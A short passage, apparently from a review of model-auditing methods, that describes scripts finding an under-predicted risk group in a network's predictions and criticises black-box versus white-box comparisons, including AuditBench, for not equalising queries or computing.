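The quality of the search can matter even when access is identical. In the same simulations, one network underestimated the risk of death for women farmers over 65. Liu and Yang wrote two scripts that used only the network's predictions. One tried every combination of up to three conditions, with an optional age limit, and found the group in under a second, although it put the age boundary at 70 instead of 65. The other split the patients step by step with a decision tree and missed the group.

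None of the comparisons between black-box and white-box methods gave both the same amount of computing. Zhong and colleagues gave both the same number of queries, but if a gradient takes as much computing as 5 to 10 ordinary runs, 10 gradients take as much as 50 to 100 queries. At 50 queries, the black-box explainer had already closed some of the gap. AuditBench equalised neither queries nor computing, and Liu and Yang limited the time for each calculation but not the total number of predictions. The reported results also leave out the computing needed to train the sparse autoencoders and activation oracles, which an auditor would have to train for any model that does not already have them.
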